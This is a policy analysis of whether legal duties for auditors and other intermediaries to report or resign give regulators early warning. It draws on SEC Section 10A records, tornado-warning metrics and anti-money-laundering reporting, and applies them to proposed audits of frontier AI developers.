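# Whether mandatory withdrawal and reporting duties make intermediaries effective early warnings on AI developers

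## The intermediaries, their duties and the case for early warning

Some laws require outside professionals, mainly company auditors and lawyers, who find serious wrongdoing at a client to report it, resign, or do both. Legislators want the authorities to learn of trouble before it harms investors or the public. An auditor can notice it sooner than a regulator because the auditor spends weeks every year examining the client's affairs, while the regulator may look only after a complaint. It is disputed whether the duties provide this early warning in practice. An auditor who must report may do so, but may also leave quietly and let a more accommodating firm take over, or the client may stop sharing anything worth reporting.

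The question now matters for AI because legislators have begun to give private auditors a role in overseeing frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026 (Northern Public Radio, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The act requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte and five co-sponsors introduced the federal *FRONTIER Act* on July 23 (LegiScan, 2026). It would add independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to check the largest developers. OpenAI backs the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require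 independent audits of AI models*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with a right to publish what they find. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes that proposal and the doubts about it.

Much of this comes from accounting. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer and its auditor may hold no financial interest in each other, the auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and the lead auditor must sign. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for a "PCAOB-for-AI", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created to police auditors after Enron collapsed. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the borrowing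 has not gone far enough, because oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. If AI law is to copy the company audit, it matters whether the auditor's duty to warn ever worked there.

### Intermediaries and gatekeepers

The usual model of regulation has two parties, one that makes the rules and one that must follow them. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third. In its regulator-intermediary-target model, the regulator influences the target through an intermediary, which is any actor that works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to change how the target behaves. Regulators use intermediaries because the intermediary has something the regulator lacks, whether people on the spot, specialist knowledge, independence or greater credibility with the companies concerned.

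That definition is wide enough to cover campaign groups and even states. The intermediaries that could give early warning are a narrower group of private parties that check a regulated company and whose findings a regulator or the public relies on. Company auditors are the standard case. AI evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities or examine a developer's safeguards, are a new one. Lawyers fit less well because their job is to advise and defend the client, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has given those who represent public companies some of the same work. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) applied the three-party model to AI to support a scheme of licensed private regulators that resembles the later proposals for IVOs.

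In many of these arrangements, the target hires and pays the intermediary. Abbott and Levi-Faur point out that independence is a matter of degree, and that an intermediary that is independent on paper may be less so in practice if it relies on the target for money or for its appointment. Two of their examples are credit rating agencies, which earned huge profits before the financial crisis while failing at the job regulators relied on them to do, and the private auditors who had recently certified the Karachi factory that burned in 2012. In a follow-up, *Enriching the RIT framework*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal emphasize how intermediaries are chosen, and by whom.

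Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examines the same professions through liability law, considering when people should be liable for misconduct they neither commit nor chiefly profit from but might be able to prevent. Accountants and lawyers with fraudulent clients are among its first examples. Unlike whistleblowers, who disclose what they know, gatekeepers act by refusing to cooperate. A US public company needs an accountant's sign-off before it releases its annual report, so an accountant can hold up a false report by refusing to sign. Refusal achieves little, however, if the client can get the same signature elsewhere.

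Gatekeeping and early warning are different jobs, because an intermediary can stop a false report by refusing to sign it without anyone outside learning why, or can warn the regulator without stopping the misconduct. Mandatory withdrawal, the duty to end the engagement when the client does not correct serious wrongdoing, is attractive because it seems to do both. The client loses the intermediary's signature, and outsiders can infer from the vacancy that something may be wrong.

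The FRONTIER Act gives an IVO no veto over the release of a model. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who may then suspend or restrict the model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Under such a law, an AI intermediary's role would mainly be to warn rather than to block releases, so the quality of its warnings would matter more.

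### Exit, voice and the four duties

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two responses to an organisation that is going wrong. People can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it by speaking up, which he called voice. Voice includes complaints to the management and appeals to a higher authority or the public. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave, but when leaving is easy, people tend to leave without complaining.

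The duties that legislators impose on intermediaries are compulsory forms of exit and voice, and there are four of them:

- Reporting up means telling the client's own senior officers or board. Under Part 205, the SEC's rules of conduct for lawyers who represent public companies before it, a lawyer with evidence of a serious violation must take it to the company's chief legal officer and, if the response is inadequate, to the board.
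- Reporting out means telling a regulator or another outsider. The referral to the Secretary of Commerce in the FRONTIER Act is an example, and the IVO would have 72 hours to make it.
- Mandatory withdrawal is exit. The American Bar Association's model rules tell a lawyer to stop representing a client when carrying on would break the law.
- Notice on departure adds a small amount of voice to an exit. A US public company must tell the SEC within four business days that its auditor has resigned, and must ask the auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account.

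A law can impose any one of these duties alone. Part 205 requires a lawyer to report up, and permits but does not require a report to the SEC in some circumstances. The IVO in the U.S. House of Representatives bill must report out, but the bill's sections on auditors and IVOs contain no duty to resign or to explain a departure. A lawyer can satisfy the bar's withdrawal rule by resigning without telling outsiders the real reason. The rule requiring a filing after an auditor departs does not require any auditor to leave.

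Legislators can also combine these duties. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act requires an auditor's finding of illegal acts to go first to the client's board and then, if the acts are not corrected, to the SEC. In a noisy withdrawal, the professional leaves and tells the regulator so, or disowns earlier work, without revealing the client's confidences. Every version also needs a trigger, meaning the facts and the degree of certainty that bring the duty into force.

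The choice among the duties matters because they fail in different ways. Reporting up leaves the warning with people who may be responsible for the problem or have a deadline to meet. Brundage and colleagues describe what happened at Boeing before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing employees act as its representatives in certifying the aircraft. In internal surveys, 39% felt undue pressure from managers, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported a safety problem. Managers often overruled the technical experts who spoke up anyway. As employees, they had more to lose than an outside auditor would, but an auditor who wants next year's contract faces a milder form of the same pressure.

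Withdrawal removes the best-informed observer when observation is most useful. Reporting out can leave the observer in place, but the company then has reason to be careful around that observer.

### The argument in six premises

The case for these duties is that intermediaries see things regulators cannot, so the law should require them to report what they see, or at least to withdraw in a way that others will notice. The full argument has six premises.

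1. *The intermediary sees serious misconduct.* A client that is breaking the law usually tries to hide it. Brundage and colleagues sort AI audits into four levels of assurance, and only at the highest can the auditor rule out significant deception by the developer. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

2. *The duty makes it report.* An auditor can see the facts and still decide that they fall just short of the trigger. Money makes that easier. Other professions start to worry about an auditor's independence when one client supplies 10% or 15% of its annual fees, and there are so few frontier developers that AI auditors may find it hard to stay under such a limit. Amodei's embedded evaluators would face a social version of the problem, which the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, speaking to Krywko, called "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

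3. *Its departure informs outsiders.* Auditors also leave over fees, staffing and ordinary quarrels. A resignation works as a warning only if outsiders can tell the alarming ones from the rest.

4. *The client cannot undo the warning by hiring someone else.* Opinion shopping is the practice of choosing, keeping or replacing an auditor in order to get a more favourable opinion. If a successor signs within weeks, the resignation starts to look like a disagreement between professionals.

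5. *The client goes on showing it what matters.* Formal rights of access do not settle this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily." A law can compel a company to hand over documents much more easily than it can compel an engineer to be candid.

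6. *Whoever receives the warning acts in time.* That takes staff who can understand the report, legal power to intervene, and enough time left for intervention to make a difference.

Not every duty depends on all six premises. A report that goes straight to the regulator does not depend on premise 3, because the regulator has the reason in writing, and it depends less on premise 4, because a new auditor's approval does not erase what the old one reported. A bare duty to withdraw depends heavily on both. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each premise holds four times out of five, independently of the others. All six then hold together about 26% of the time, while the four that a direct report needs most (1, 2, 5 and 6) hold together about 41% of the time. The real probabilities are unknown and the premises are surely not independent, but the example shows that premises can each be likely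 and still be unlikely to all hold together.

Premises 2 and 5 are also in tension. The more certain a client is that its auditor will report, the more it gains by withholding information from the auditor. A law that strengthens the reporting duty could therefore lead to fewer warnings, or to warnings about less important things.

The chain leaves out one way the duty can work. A client that knows its auditor must go to the regulator may correct the problem as soon as the auditor raises it, so no outsider ever hears a warning. A handful of reports a year could therefore mean that the duty works very well or that nearly everyone ignores it. Telling which is true requires evidence about what auditors knew and what clients did next.

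Such evidence comes mostly from finance and law, where the duties have existed for decades and researchers can compare resignations and reports with later frauds and enforcement cases. No AI regime has produced a comparable record yet, because Illinois enacted its law only in July 2026 and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. The outside assessments that developers already commission are little help. Brundage and colleagues describe how these are mostly done under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and sometimes the public never learns who the evaluator was. An evaluator could have resigned in protest without leaving any public record for researchers to study.

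The older professions also had clearer standards to apply. A financial auditor checks accounts against detailed accounting rules. For AI, it "remains notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), and Krywko reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. An AI auditor with a duty to report serious failings would therefore often have to decide first what counts as a serious failing.

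## What makes a warning effective

### Four measures

Every year the US National Weather Service grades its tornado warnings on three measures that could also be used for an auditor's warnings. The probability of detection is, roughly, the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned people about, and the service aims for at least 72%. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, and the target is 71% or less. Lead time is the time between the warning and the tornado, with a target of 13 minutes. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* that the service has no data on what people do when they hear a warning.

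For an intermediary's warnings, the four measures become:

- Detection rate: the share of serious misconduct cases that produce a warning.
- Precision: the share of warnings that turn out to concern real misconduct, or one minus the false alarm ratio.
- Lead time: how long the warning comes before the harm, or before outsiders would have found out anyway.
- Response: whether the people who receive the warning investigate or intervene.

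It is easy to measure lead time in a way that gives credit to late warnings. The Weather Service's official figure averages the lead time for each minute a tornado lasts, so a warning issued after touchdown can still have a positive lead time. Bewley and colleagues give the example of a 2022 tornado near Dallas that stayed on the ground for 16 minutes. The warning came seven minutes after it touched down, yet the official lead time was 2.65 minutes. Similarly, if researchers counted only the months between an auditor's resignation and an indictment, an auditor who resigned after newspapers had reported the problem would still get credit for a warning.

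Reports of price-fixing cartels can come very late. Many competition authorities run leniency programmes, which spare a cartel member from punishment if it confesses and helps to convict the others. Harrington (2016), in *Successes and Challenges in the Fight against Cartels*, cites research on 110 European Commission cases from 1996 to 2012 in which a company received leniency. The company applied before the cartel had collapsed in only 13 of them, probably because confessing while a cartel still works means giving up future profits. An auditor may have a similar incentive to wait, since it loses the least in fees by reporting a client that is about to fail. A warning about an AI developer may come too late once the developer has released a model. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, no regulator can recall them.

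Of these measures, governments seem most willing to leave response unchecked. American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies had used the main government portal to look at only about 5.4% of the reports that banks and others filed from 2014 through 2023. Banks must also report transactions that merely look suspicious. They and other businesses filed 4.8 million of those reports in fiscal year 2025, according to *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them. Among the criminal investigations that the US tax authority opened that year, 11.7% began with a filing under the bank reporting laws, but 88.6% had at least one such filing about the main suspect. Investigators therefore seem to use the reports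 mostly as evidence in cases that started some other way, which is valuable but does not provide early warning.

### What a lower trigger costs

There is a trade-off between detection and precision, which *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) explains with signal detection theory. Storms that produce a tornado tend to show more evidence beforehand than storms that don't, but the two groups overlap. A forecaster issues a warning when the evidence passes a threshold. Because of the overlap, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases the number of missed tornadoes.

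The same model applies to auditors. Imagine 10,000 companies, of which 300 have seriously false accounts. Suppose the strength of the evidence the auditor sees follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, but the average is two standard deviations higher among the 300 than among the honest companies. The table shows what happens when the law requires a report at three, two or one standard deviations above the honest average. The 3% rate of false accounts is close to the real rate of serious restatements, but the other numbers are invented.

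| Evidence that triggers a report | Real cases reported, of 300 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 48 | 13 | 79% |
| Strong | 150 | 221 | 40% |
| Moderate | 252 | 1,539 | 14% |

With the loosest trigger, the auditor reports about five times as many real cases as with the strictest, but raises more than a hundred times as many false alarms. Only better evidence can both increase the real cases reported and reduce false alarms. If the safe and unsafe averages were three standard deviations apart, the auditor could report the same 252 real cases with 221 false alarms instead of 1,539. AI auditors would probably start with a small gap between the averages, because their tests do not yet measure dangerous properties reliably, and no choice of trigger can make up for that.

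After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, Weather Service forecasters came under pressure to issue fewer false alarms, and from 2012 they seem to have demanded more evidence before warning. Brooks and Correia found that false alarms fell, but so did the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of in advance, from 70% in 2011 to only about half from 2013 to 2016. Forecasters' skill at telling tornadoes from harmless storms had not changed. Most of the extra misses were weak tornadoes. The average lead time for tornadoes that they did warn of in advance also dropped, from 18.8 minutes over 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes over 2012–2016, partly because of a separate decision to issue shorter warnings. Waiting for certainty takes time, so an auditor who must be nearly sure of a fraud before reporting it will report later as well as less often.

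Where to set the trigger depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed case does *L* of avoidable harm and a false alarm does *C*, a report is worth making whenever the probability of real misconduct is above *C*/(*C* + *L*). When a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, that means reporting anything with more than a 5% chance of being real. Brooks and Correia knew of no estimate of these harms even for tornadoes. Still, people accept low precision where a miss would be terrible. In 2020, US child protection agencies substantiated 17% of the reports of suspected abuse they received, according to *Protocolized abuse screening to decrease provider bias and increase capture*, though some of the others may well have been true.

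Pressure to report can produce more reports that together are less informative. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models banks that face fines for failing to report money laundering. If the fines are too high, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions they barely suspect, and the authorities can no longer pick out the serious ones. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) looked for this effect in Italy by comparing banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not confined to poor ones, so pressure to report doesn't necessarily make reports less useful. It may matter that inspectors can check the quality of a bank's reports, while fines for failing to report penalize only omissions.

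### Auditor changes as a warning

In company accounting, a possible warning sign, a change of auditor, can be checked against later announcements of serious errors. A company that finds a serious error in its published accounts must tell investors to stop relying on them, in a notice to the SEC under Item 4.02 of Form 8-K. Accountants call the correction a "Big R" restatement. The PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025), a short paper by the audit regulator's staff, compares these restatements with changes of auditor from 2005 to 2024. About 3% of companies announced a Big R restatement each year. Of those, 29% had changed auditors within the year before the announcement, compared with 11% of the broader population (including the restating companies) in an average year.

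Suppose an investor treated every change of auditor as an alarm. In a typical year, 10,000 companies would have about 1,100 changes of auditor and about 300 serious restatements, 87 of which would follow a change. So about 8% of the companies that changed auditor would restate (87 of 1,100), against about 2.4% of the others (213 of 8,900). If changes were unrelated to restatements, only 33 of the 300 would follow a change.

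A company that has just changed auditor is more than three times as likely to restate, so the signal is real. But 1,013 of the 1,100 alarms, more than nine in ten, are false, and 213 of the 300 restatements come with no alarm. These figures are rough because they treat twenty years of averages as one typical year. They also count an alarm as false if the company has errors that nobody has found yet.

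A warning signal is less precise when the events it predicts are rarer. If serious errors were ten times less common and the signal were otherwise just as good, fewer than 1% of the changes would precede one. This matters for AI because the events that legislators fear most are rare or have never happened. But a regulator watching a handful of frontier AI developers could look into every auditor's departure, which the SEC could hardly do for thousands of listed companies.

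Not all of the 87 are warnings. A new auditor may find an error that the old auditor missed, in which case the change led to the discovery and the old auditor had nothing to warn about. The figures also mix resignations with dismissals, and a company may dismiss its auditor after insiders already know about the error. The 29% is therefore better read as an upper limit on how often a departing auditor gave outsiders advance notice of a serious restatement.

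### Reading a low count of reports

Direct reports to a regulator should be far more precise than changes of auditor, because the auditor states the reason. Such reports are also rare. GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* examined why in 2000. When GAO updated its count in 2003, the SEC had received 29 reports under Section 10A since the duty took effect in 1996. A count that low could mean that the duty is working or that it is failing.

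Suppose that auditors find 60 serious illegal acts in a year. Clients correct 54 of them because they fear being reported, and the auditors report the other six. Now suppose that clients correct only six, and the auditors report six and keep quiet about 48. The regulator receives six reports in both cases, and would also receive six if the auditors noticed only six illegal acts and reported them all.

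SEC officials told GAO that auditors might be filing few Section 10A reports because clients were resolving problems before a report fell due, but also that auditors might be deciding that no report was required. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which represents the profession, accepted only the first explanation. It said few reports should be expected because managers and boards usually act in time. Both the SEC and the Institute had an interest in their answers, and neither had the data to settle the question. The SEC has also defended the duty on two grounds that imply different numbers of reports. It has said that the reports give it early warning of illegal acts, and that the duty gives auditors leverage to make managers correct those acts, which leaves fewer to report.

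High counts are just as hard to interpret. Harrington lists the large number of leniency applications as both an encouraging and a discouraging sign in the fight against cartels. Many applications may mean that the authorities are catching more cartels, or that companies keep forming them. He adds that nobody knows how many cartels go undiscovered.

Changes in the number of reports over time can help show whether a duty works. If a new duty starts to catch offenders, reports should jump when it takes effect, and if it then deters people, they should decline. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, built a model of how cartels form and collapse and applied it to twenty years of American cartel cases. The pattern of cases was consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. Harrington, writing later, knew of no country where the number of cases had started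 to fall. For an auditor's duty, few reports from the start would be a worse sign than a burst followed by a decline, though clients who knew the law was coming might have corrected their conduct before it took effect.

The most telling evidence would come from frauds that somebody else exposed later, because if the auditor knew about such a fraud and did not report it to the authorities, the silence cannot be explained by the client having corrected the problem. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection relied on employees, the media and industry regulators rather than on auditors, investors or the SEC. That counts against a high detection rate for auditors, but it does not show how many of them knew. The sample also probably omits frauds that clients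 stopped because their auditors threatened to report them.

Wells Fargo's auditor, KPMG, did know about some of the bank's misconduct. Bank employees had opened accounts that customers never asked for, and in 2016 the bank settled with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Doughtie (2016), then KPMG's chief executive, told four senators that the firm had become aware of illegal conduct by the bank's employees, including incidents of these sales practices. KPMG had satisfied itself that the right managers knew, and had concluded that the effect on the bank's financial statements was insignificant, since the fees involved came to less than $5 million over five years at a bank that earned about $23 billion in 2015 alone. Senator Warren's office (2017) stressed that KPMG had known years before the settlement and had still given the bank five clean audit reports in a row.

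By KPMG's account, it did not disobey the duty to report, because it assessed the misconduct by its effect on the financial statements, and that effect was small. Customers with fake accounts would judge the misconduct differently. An auditor who knew and did not report may have broken the duty, which calls for enforcement against the auditor, or the duty's trigger may have left the misconduct out, which calls for a change in the law. It is also unclear how much a report would have added, because Doughtie wrote that the press had widely covered the bank's 2013 investigation and a 2015 lawsuit by the Los Angeles city attorney. The PCAOB planned to widen auditors' duties concerning clients' breaches of the law, then shelved the plan after Donald Trump's election. In 2026 it asked the public whether to take the plan up again, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB seeks public input on standard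 setting priorities for the first time* (2026).

Scandals and enforcement cases can reveal auditors who kept quiet, but they provide little evidence about clients who corrected the problem. To learn about those clients, a regulator would have to take a random sample of audits, read the working papers for illegal acts that the auditor had raised with the client, and record what the client did next. If clients had promptly corrected nearly all of these acts, six reports a year would be a good sign.

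## Auditors' duty to report illegal acts to the SEC

Section 10A is the duty with a long record that comes closest to what legislators now want from AI auditors. A private firm checks a company at the company's expense and must make sure a regulator learns of serious lawbreaking. The record is evidence about two premises of the early-warning argument: that a legal duty makes the intermediary report (premise 2) and that whoever receives the report acts in time (premise 6).

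Congress enacted Section 10A in December 1995 as part of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. The section was supposed to help the SEC hear about frauds sooner, but the same act made it harder for defrauded investors to sue companies and their accountants, as Representative John Dingell recalled in a letter (Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats, 2003).

### From the auditor's suspicion to the SEC

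The text of Section 10A, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, defines an illegal act as a breach of any law, or of any rule with the force of law. Auditors do not have to search for all of these. They must design their procedures to find illegal acts that would directly and materially change the numbers in the accounts. An auditor need not go looking for illegal waste dumping, for example, but must respond to signs of it that turn up during the audit. The response has five steps:

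1. The auditor learns of a possible illegal act, decides whether it is likely that one occurred, and considers the effect on the financial statements, including any fines and damages.
2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the board or its audit committee knows.
3. The auditor then considers three conditions. The act must have a material effect on the financial statements, which roughly means one that would matter to investors. Senior management and the board must have failed to take timely and appropriate action. That failure must also be serious enough to justify resigning or departing from the standard audit report. If the auditor concludes that all three conditions hold, it must report this directly to the board as soon as practicable.
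4. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the auditor does not receive the copy in time, it has one more business day to send the SEC its own report.

If the auditor reports to the board on a Monday, the SEC should therefore hear by the end of Wednesday. But the first three steps have no fixed deadline. The auditor may need weeks to investigate, and the board gets time to correct the problem. An AI law that copied only the one-day deadlines would speed up only the end of a process that might take months.

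An auditor that resigns after receiving no copy of the notice must still send its report to the SEC, but summaries of the law often leave this unclear. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025) says that an auditor in this position "must resign the engagement or furnish a copy" of its report, which makes resigning sound like an alternative to reporting. Paragraph (b)(3) of the statute does offer that choice when read alone, but paragraph (b)(4) requires an auditor that resigns at this point to send its report by the same deadline. When the SEC adopted Rule 10A-1 in 1997 to implement the section, it wrote that resignation "does not negate" the obligation to send the report.

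Paragraph (b)(4) applies only after the auditor has reported to the board, and the statute has no provision for an auditor that tells management about a problem and resigns before step 3. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) notes that the requirements of Section 10A still apply after a resignation. That would cover an auditor that had reached all three conclusions and kept them private, but one that resigned before reaching them would have no conclusions to report.

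Step 4 has another gap. Rule 10A-1, which FindLaw reproduces, lets the company send the SEC either the auditor's report or its own summary of it, and add its own views. The auditor has to write to the SEC only if it does not receive its copy of the notice. A board could therefore send a reassuring summary on time, and Section 10A would not require the auditor to correct it. The SEC's 1997 release describes a stricter rule for the auditors of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. Those auditors had to contact the SEC if they received no copy within 24 hours or if they disagreed with what the firm had written.

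Notices and reports under Section 10A are confidential. The SEC argued in 1997 that publishing them too early could interfere with an investigation or prejudice a trial. Investors may learn something from the separate public filing made when an auditor leaves, but the report itself warns only the SEC, so its value depends almost entirely on what the SEC does with it.

The section also bars private lawsuits against an auditor over the findings in its report to the SEC, though the auditor may still lose the client. It provides a civil penalty for silence, but only when an auditor wilfully fails to send the SEC the report required at the last stage. That penalty does not cover an auditor that wrongly decides in step 3 that the conditions do not hold. The SEC can use its other powers against such an auditor, but it first has to show that a professional judgement was wrong.

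### What happened to the first 29 reports

The SEC had received six reports by December 14, 1999, according to GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2000). It received another 23 over the next 41 months, for a total of 29 by May 15, 2003. The rate rose from about one and a half reports a year to nearly seven. The early rate was low partly because the first audits under the new duty covered 1996 and mostly ended in 1997, but the rate more than tripled even when counted from 1997.

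During those 41 months, the SEC brought its first cases against auditors for failing to report, and Enron collapsed along with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Misconduct may also have become more common, or clients less willing to correct it. It seems at least as likely that auditors became more willing to report once staying silent looked risky. If so, some of their earlier silence reflected reluctance to report rather than good behavior by clients.

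SEC officials told GAO that they investigated every Section 10A report. By May 2003, the 29 companies stood as follows:

| Outcome by May 2003 | Companies |
|---|---|
| SEC had brought an action | 8 |
| SEC investigation still open | 10 |
| Closed without formal action | 11 |

The SEC had acted against eight of the 19 companies whose cases it had resolved, or 42%. Depending on how the ten open investigations ended, the final share for all 29 would be between 28% and 62%. The eight actions included cases of fraudulently valued assets and improperly booked revenue. By comparison, a change of auditor precedes a serious restatement only about 8% of the time. The two figures measure different outcomes, but a report that states the reason is a much better signal than a departure.

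The 11 closed cases were not necessarily false alarms. Some of the companies were very small, no longer publicly traded or out of business. Others took remedial action after talking to the SEC, such as getting an outside review of their quarterly accounts. The duty worked in those cases, because the SEC obtained a correction that the auditor could not get alone. GAO did not count how many companies took such action.

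The evidence on attention therefore supports Premise 6 fairly well. Law enforcement agencies looked at about one in twenty of the cash reports that American banks filed, while the SEC says it investigated every report from an auditor, which it could do because there were so few. A much lower reporting threshold would have brought in more reports and left the SEC less time for each.

It is harder to judge whether the SEC acted in time, because GAO published no dates for the misconduct or the individual reports. The warning may have come too late to help investors in a company that had already gone out of business. The SEC's own standard for "early" is also modest. In its 2025 statement, it explains that Congress wanted it to receive information sooner than it would from companies' public filings. In the 1990s a company had five business days to disclose that its auditor had resigned, while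 the last two steps of Section 10A take two business days. If the auditor was about to resign anyway, the SEC gained a few days and a much clearer account of the reason. It could gain months if the auditor would otherwise have stayed and criticised the accounts only in its next annual report.

### Why there are about five reports a year

The faster pace of 2000–2003 did not last. The SEC's 2025 statement gives an average of about five reports a year over 29 years, or roughly 145 in all. An earlier version of the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* gave the same average when the duty was 15 years old. The SEC let the rule's approval under federal paperwork law lapse in 2021 because a requirement that produces fewer than ten reports a year does not need it. The SEC later asked to have the approval reinstated in case ten or more reports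 arrived in a year.

Dingell, who had requested the 2003 review, called the numbers "abysmal". The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants thought they were reasonable, though GAO noted that the institute had not specifically studied Section 10A reporting. The design of the duty and its enforcement record help in judging which view is right.

One explanation is that clients correct themselves because the duty gives auditors leverage, as the SEC believes. An auditor can tell a finance director that unless the problem is fixed, the board will get a formal report and the SEC will hear about it within two business days. If the threat is credible, the finance director has a strong reason to give in. But the auditor decides whether the three conditions hold, and a finance director who knows that the audit firm badly wants next year's fee may doubt that it will ever decide they do. The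 duty therefore gives the least leverage to the auditors most anxious to keep their clients, although they need it most.

A second explanation is that few cases meet what the SEC calls the section's "high reporting threshold". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose auditors notice 1,000 illegal acts a year that are more than trivial. Of these, 100 are material, and clients leave 10 of the material ones uncorrected. Five of those 10 are serious enough to justify the auditor resigning or departing from the standard report. The SEC would then receive five reports a year even if every auditor obeyed the law. Auditors would not have to report the 900 immaterial acts, even if the clients never stopped them.

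In its 1997 release, the SEC told auditors to judge the materiality of an illegal act by its quality as well as the amount involved, and to include liabilities that it might create later. KPMG defended its silence about Wells Fargo largely by pointing to the small fees that the fake accounts had earned. But a scheme that brings in little money can still lead to large penalties or show that managers are dishonest. Two auditors could apply the same test to the same facts and disagree about whether a report was due.

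The duty is also narrowed by the requirement that the client's failure justify a resignation or a non-standard report. By the time an auditor concludes that it does, its relationship with the client is already close to breaking down, and the duty makes the auditor tell the SEC why. The duty has much less effect on an auditor that wants to keep the client, because that auditor can decide that the board's response was good enough, in which case no report is due.

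The SEC thought some auditors had failed to report illegal acts when they should have. GAO found in 2000 that, in addition to the six reports auditors had filed, the SEC had identified seven cases in which a report might have been required. The SEC was pursuing enforcement in three of those cases and had concluded that the other four involved no apparent illegal acts that required a report.

On October 31, 2000, nearly five years after Congress passed Section 10A, the SEC brought its first actions against auditors for breaching it. By May 2003 it had brought seven actions, six of which had settled. In five of the settlements, the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC, and in the sixth they paid monetary penalties. The seventh action, filed in January 2003, was still in court.

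The SEC thus alleged about one failure to report for every four reports it received. The true share of auditors who stayed silent was probably higher, since the SEC could bring cases only over frauds it discovered. In some of these cases, the SEC also accused the auditors of falsely vouching for the accounts or breaking auditing standards, so not all of them were simply facing a difficult judgement about whether to report. A duty to report does little to get a warning from an auditor who is helping to hide the fraud, although the risk of a long suspension may discourage other auditors from helping in the first place.

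The remaining possibility is that auditors leave before the duty applies. In fiscal year 2002 the SEC received about 2,800 filings disclosing a change of auditor. Roughly half came from companies replacing Arthur Andersen, which leaves about 1,400. Nobody knows what share of those involved an auditor leaving to avoid a report, but even 1% would have been 14 cases, about twice the number of Section 10A reports the SEC was then receiving in a year.

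SEC staff knew this could happen. They told GAO that they reviewed every such filing and looked for cases in which the SEC should have received a Section 10A report. They also checked the letters that audit firms had to send the SEC whenever they stopped working for a listed client. By early 2025, according to the SEC, a firm had to send this letter about most listed companies only if the client had not disclosed the change on time. The SEC now relies more on the former client's account of the departure and any comment the auditor files on it.

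Of these explanations, the high trigger has the firmest support, because it follows from the statute and the SEC acknowledges it. The enforcement cases show that auditors' silence was also a problem. Clients probably correct many problems under pressure from their auditors, but nobody knows how many, or how many auditors leave early. Premise 2 therefore holds best in a narrow group of cases, where the misconduct is large, the client refuses to correct it and the auditor is already prepared to lose the client.

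### The attempt to make auditors look harder

Congress would have to change the statute to lower the threshold for reporting to the SEC. The PCAOB can change how auditors look for illegal acts and what they do at the start of the process, and in June 2023 it proposed to do so. The proposal would have strengthened the requirements for auditors to identify, evaluate and communicate possible breaches of law, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB calls off NOCLAR for this year* (NOCLAR means noncompliance with laws and regulations). Audit firms and state accounting societies objected. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce organised a letter-writing campaign against the proposal.

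On November 18, 2024, two weeks after the presidential election, a PCAOB spokesperson said the board would take no further action on the plan that year. *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now* (Ho, 2024) reports that the spokesperson pointed to recent guidance from the board's staff. In May 2026, new leaders dropped nearly all of the board's pending projects, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026).

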